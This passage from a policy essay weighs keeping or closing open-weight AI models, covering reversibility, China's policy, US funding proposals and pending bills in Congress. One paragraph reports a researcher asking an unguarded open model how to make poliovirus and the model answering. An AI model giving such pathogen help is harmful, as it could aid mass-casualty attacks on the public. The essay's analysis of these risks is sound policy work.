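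Closure would be hardest to reverse for countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites research by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions (groups of data centres whose computing power anyone can rent) and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. The other countries would depend on foreign hosts, and Gomes points out that cheaper services would not end this dependence. A government that wanted to reopen the path could not do so itself, because companies in the United States or China would make that decision.

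One proposal would preserve outside expertise while the most advanced models stay closed. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues that any company releasing a frontier model should have to publish a small version distilled from it and trained with the same data and objectives. Outsiders could study the small model, and the company could apply what they learned to the large one. As with research on older open models, outsiders could not study dangers that appear only in larger models.

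OpenAI's successful return to open weights with gpt-oss is the best evidence that closure can be reversed. But Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers had maintained the tools, hosting services and skills for open models while OpenAI's language models were closed. One company can evidently reopen while others stay open, though no comparable case shows whether an industry could reopen after everyone had closed.

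### Which mistake would be worse?

The best argument for staying closed at first is that wrongly releasing a model could be much worse than wrongly withholding one. A needless delay means losing some of the benefits of openness for a while, and may weaken the open ecosystem, but people can still rebuild it. Nobody can undo the release of a model that can help make a pandemic virus, and the harm could be enormous.

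There is good evidence that published models stay available, since copies of LLaMA survived Meta's attempts to remove them. Evidence that any open model can already contribute to a catastrophe is much weaker. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, told a Chinese open model without guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, which shows that it no longer refused such requests, but not that its instructions would have worked.

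Defenders of openness have a strong argument against one country closing its models alone, because that country would still face the dangers of everyone else's. If American developers stopped publishing weights, American companies could keep using the Chinese models that already receive 89% of their spending on open models. The United States would lose influence over open models while its exposure to them barely changed. This argument has good market evidence behind it, but it would lose much of its force if the United States and China restricted dangerous releases together.

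### China's support for openness and control

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance development and security. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for open source and openness in a speech in July 2026, but he also called for security and controllability, and ended by urging better precautions against loss of control. Chinese regulations on generative AI also commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster therefore disagrees with some observers who concluded from the speech that China had committed itself to open models whatever the risk.

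The Chinese government has several reasons to allow open releases, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. Because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips, Chinese developers struggle to serve many users while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other companies do some of the hosting.

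Yet the Chinese government could stop these releases, by law or by less formal means. Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks of publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. He doubts that fear of political dissent will change their minds, because people who use AI to organise protests would still have to reach others through closely monitored networks. He thinks a serious threat to Chinese computer systems is more likely to do so. These are hypotheses drawn from conversations with experts, not announced policy.

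Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post (Shen, 2026) that China might come to see such models as too dangerous to release, especially openly, as their cyber and biological risks approach those of Claude Mythos. DeepSeek's tiers suggest that some Chinese companies are already becoming more cautious.

New open models therefore depend heavily on decisions in Beijing, which could change quickly. This makes the open path less permanent than it looks and largely outside other governments' control. A Chinese ban could remove the main source of better open models within months, unless developers elsewhere filled the gap.

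### American plans to support open models

Several American proposals aim to fill that gap before it appears. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that a US ban on open models would be a mistake. He proposes three measures:

1. The government would promise to pay tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met set standards for performance and safety.
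2. Agencies that benefit most from running and customising their own models would prefer secure, capable American open models to closed ones.
3. Closed developers would consider selling American open developers the right to train on their models' answers.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a trade instead. The leading developers would get the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish theirs irregularly, which makes it hard to plan around them.

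Both plans keep some option value by attaching safety conditions to each model, though a fixed schedule would weaken this if evaluators felt pressure to approve a model on time. A government can also end payments on delivery by no longer offering them, but an agency that has spent years building its systems around open models would find it much harder to change course. If a government is unsure how dangerous future open models will be, payments on delivery are the safer form of support.

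On safety, Hedlin argues that the United States could develop safeguards that are difficult to remove and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He notes that the United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, and that safety research can require a lot of it. The data-filtering experiments on small models give this plan some support. But people who want to misuse AI could still choose a more dangerous Chinese model, so the benefit would come mostly from preventing accidents and from any safeguards that Chinese developers adopted.

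He also expects American open models to make an agreement with China easier. A proposal to limit advanced open models could look like an attempt to cripple China's industry if China alone had them, but if both countries had them, each would be giving up something similar. This seems reasonable as a negotiating argument, though it requires the United States to create more of the models it would be offering to limit.

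### How bills in Congress treat open weights

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what has to happen before a release:

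| Bill | Who would assess models | Main requirement before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Testing against government safety standards |

A requirement for approval before release suits open weights best, because a government cannot prevent copies from spreading after release. But officials would have to decide when they knew least about the model's effects, which is the problem Collingridge identified.

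A law can treat publishing a model as a separate decision from hosting it. Under the original July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), publishing the weights of an existing model could count as a "substantial modification", like adding a major feature. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-leader, the developer would then have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks no later than the release. The report would give outsiders information about the decision, but the developer would not need anyone's permission to release the weights.

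The July bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover versions made by altering the model's weights. But it would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. A stranger running a copy downloaded months earlier does not appear to belong to any of these groups. For an open model, the order would therefore mostly stop further distribution by the developer.

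The July text of the bill could limit what a later government can do. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

The other detail is the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer might argue that anything an existing open model can do is already publicly available, so each release would narrow the law. But the bill's exemption for publicly accessible information applies only when the information comes from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of model behind chatbots. This suggests that the release of other models would not narrow the law. Congress could settle the matter by using the same wording in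 the definition and the exemption.

European rules have a gap for small-scale changes to models. Gomes notes that under the EU's guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant.

The SAFE AI Act has support from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but do not mention open weights. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That could discourage open releases without banning them, because developers would be responsible for copies they could neither monitor nor correct.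 The effect would depend on whether liability continued after someone else altered the model.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If recent trends continue, open models would outperform today's best closed ones well before then.

An earlier proposal in Congress was more explicit. It would have banned the deployment of the most advanced models, including by open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The Trump administration now reviews models under its own framework, but it had not published that framework by mid-October 2026, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

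Even a clear American rule would bind American developers much more tightly than Chinese ones. A Chinese company could publish a model from China without American approval, and the US government would then have to act against the websites and cloud companies that offered it. A strict American approval system could leave Americans choosing between approved closed models and foreign open ones that no American official had tested.
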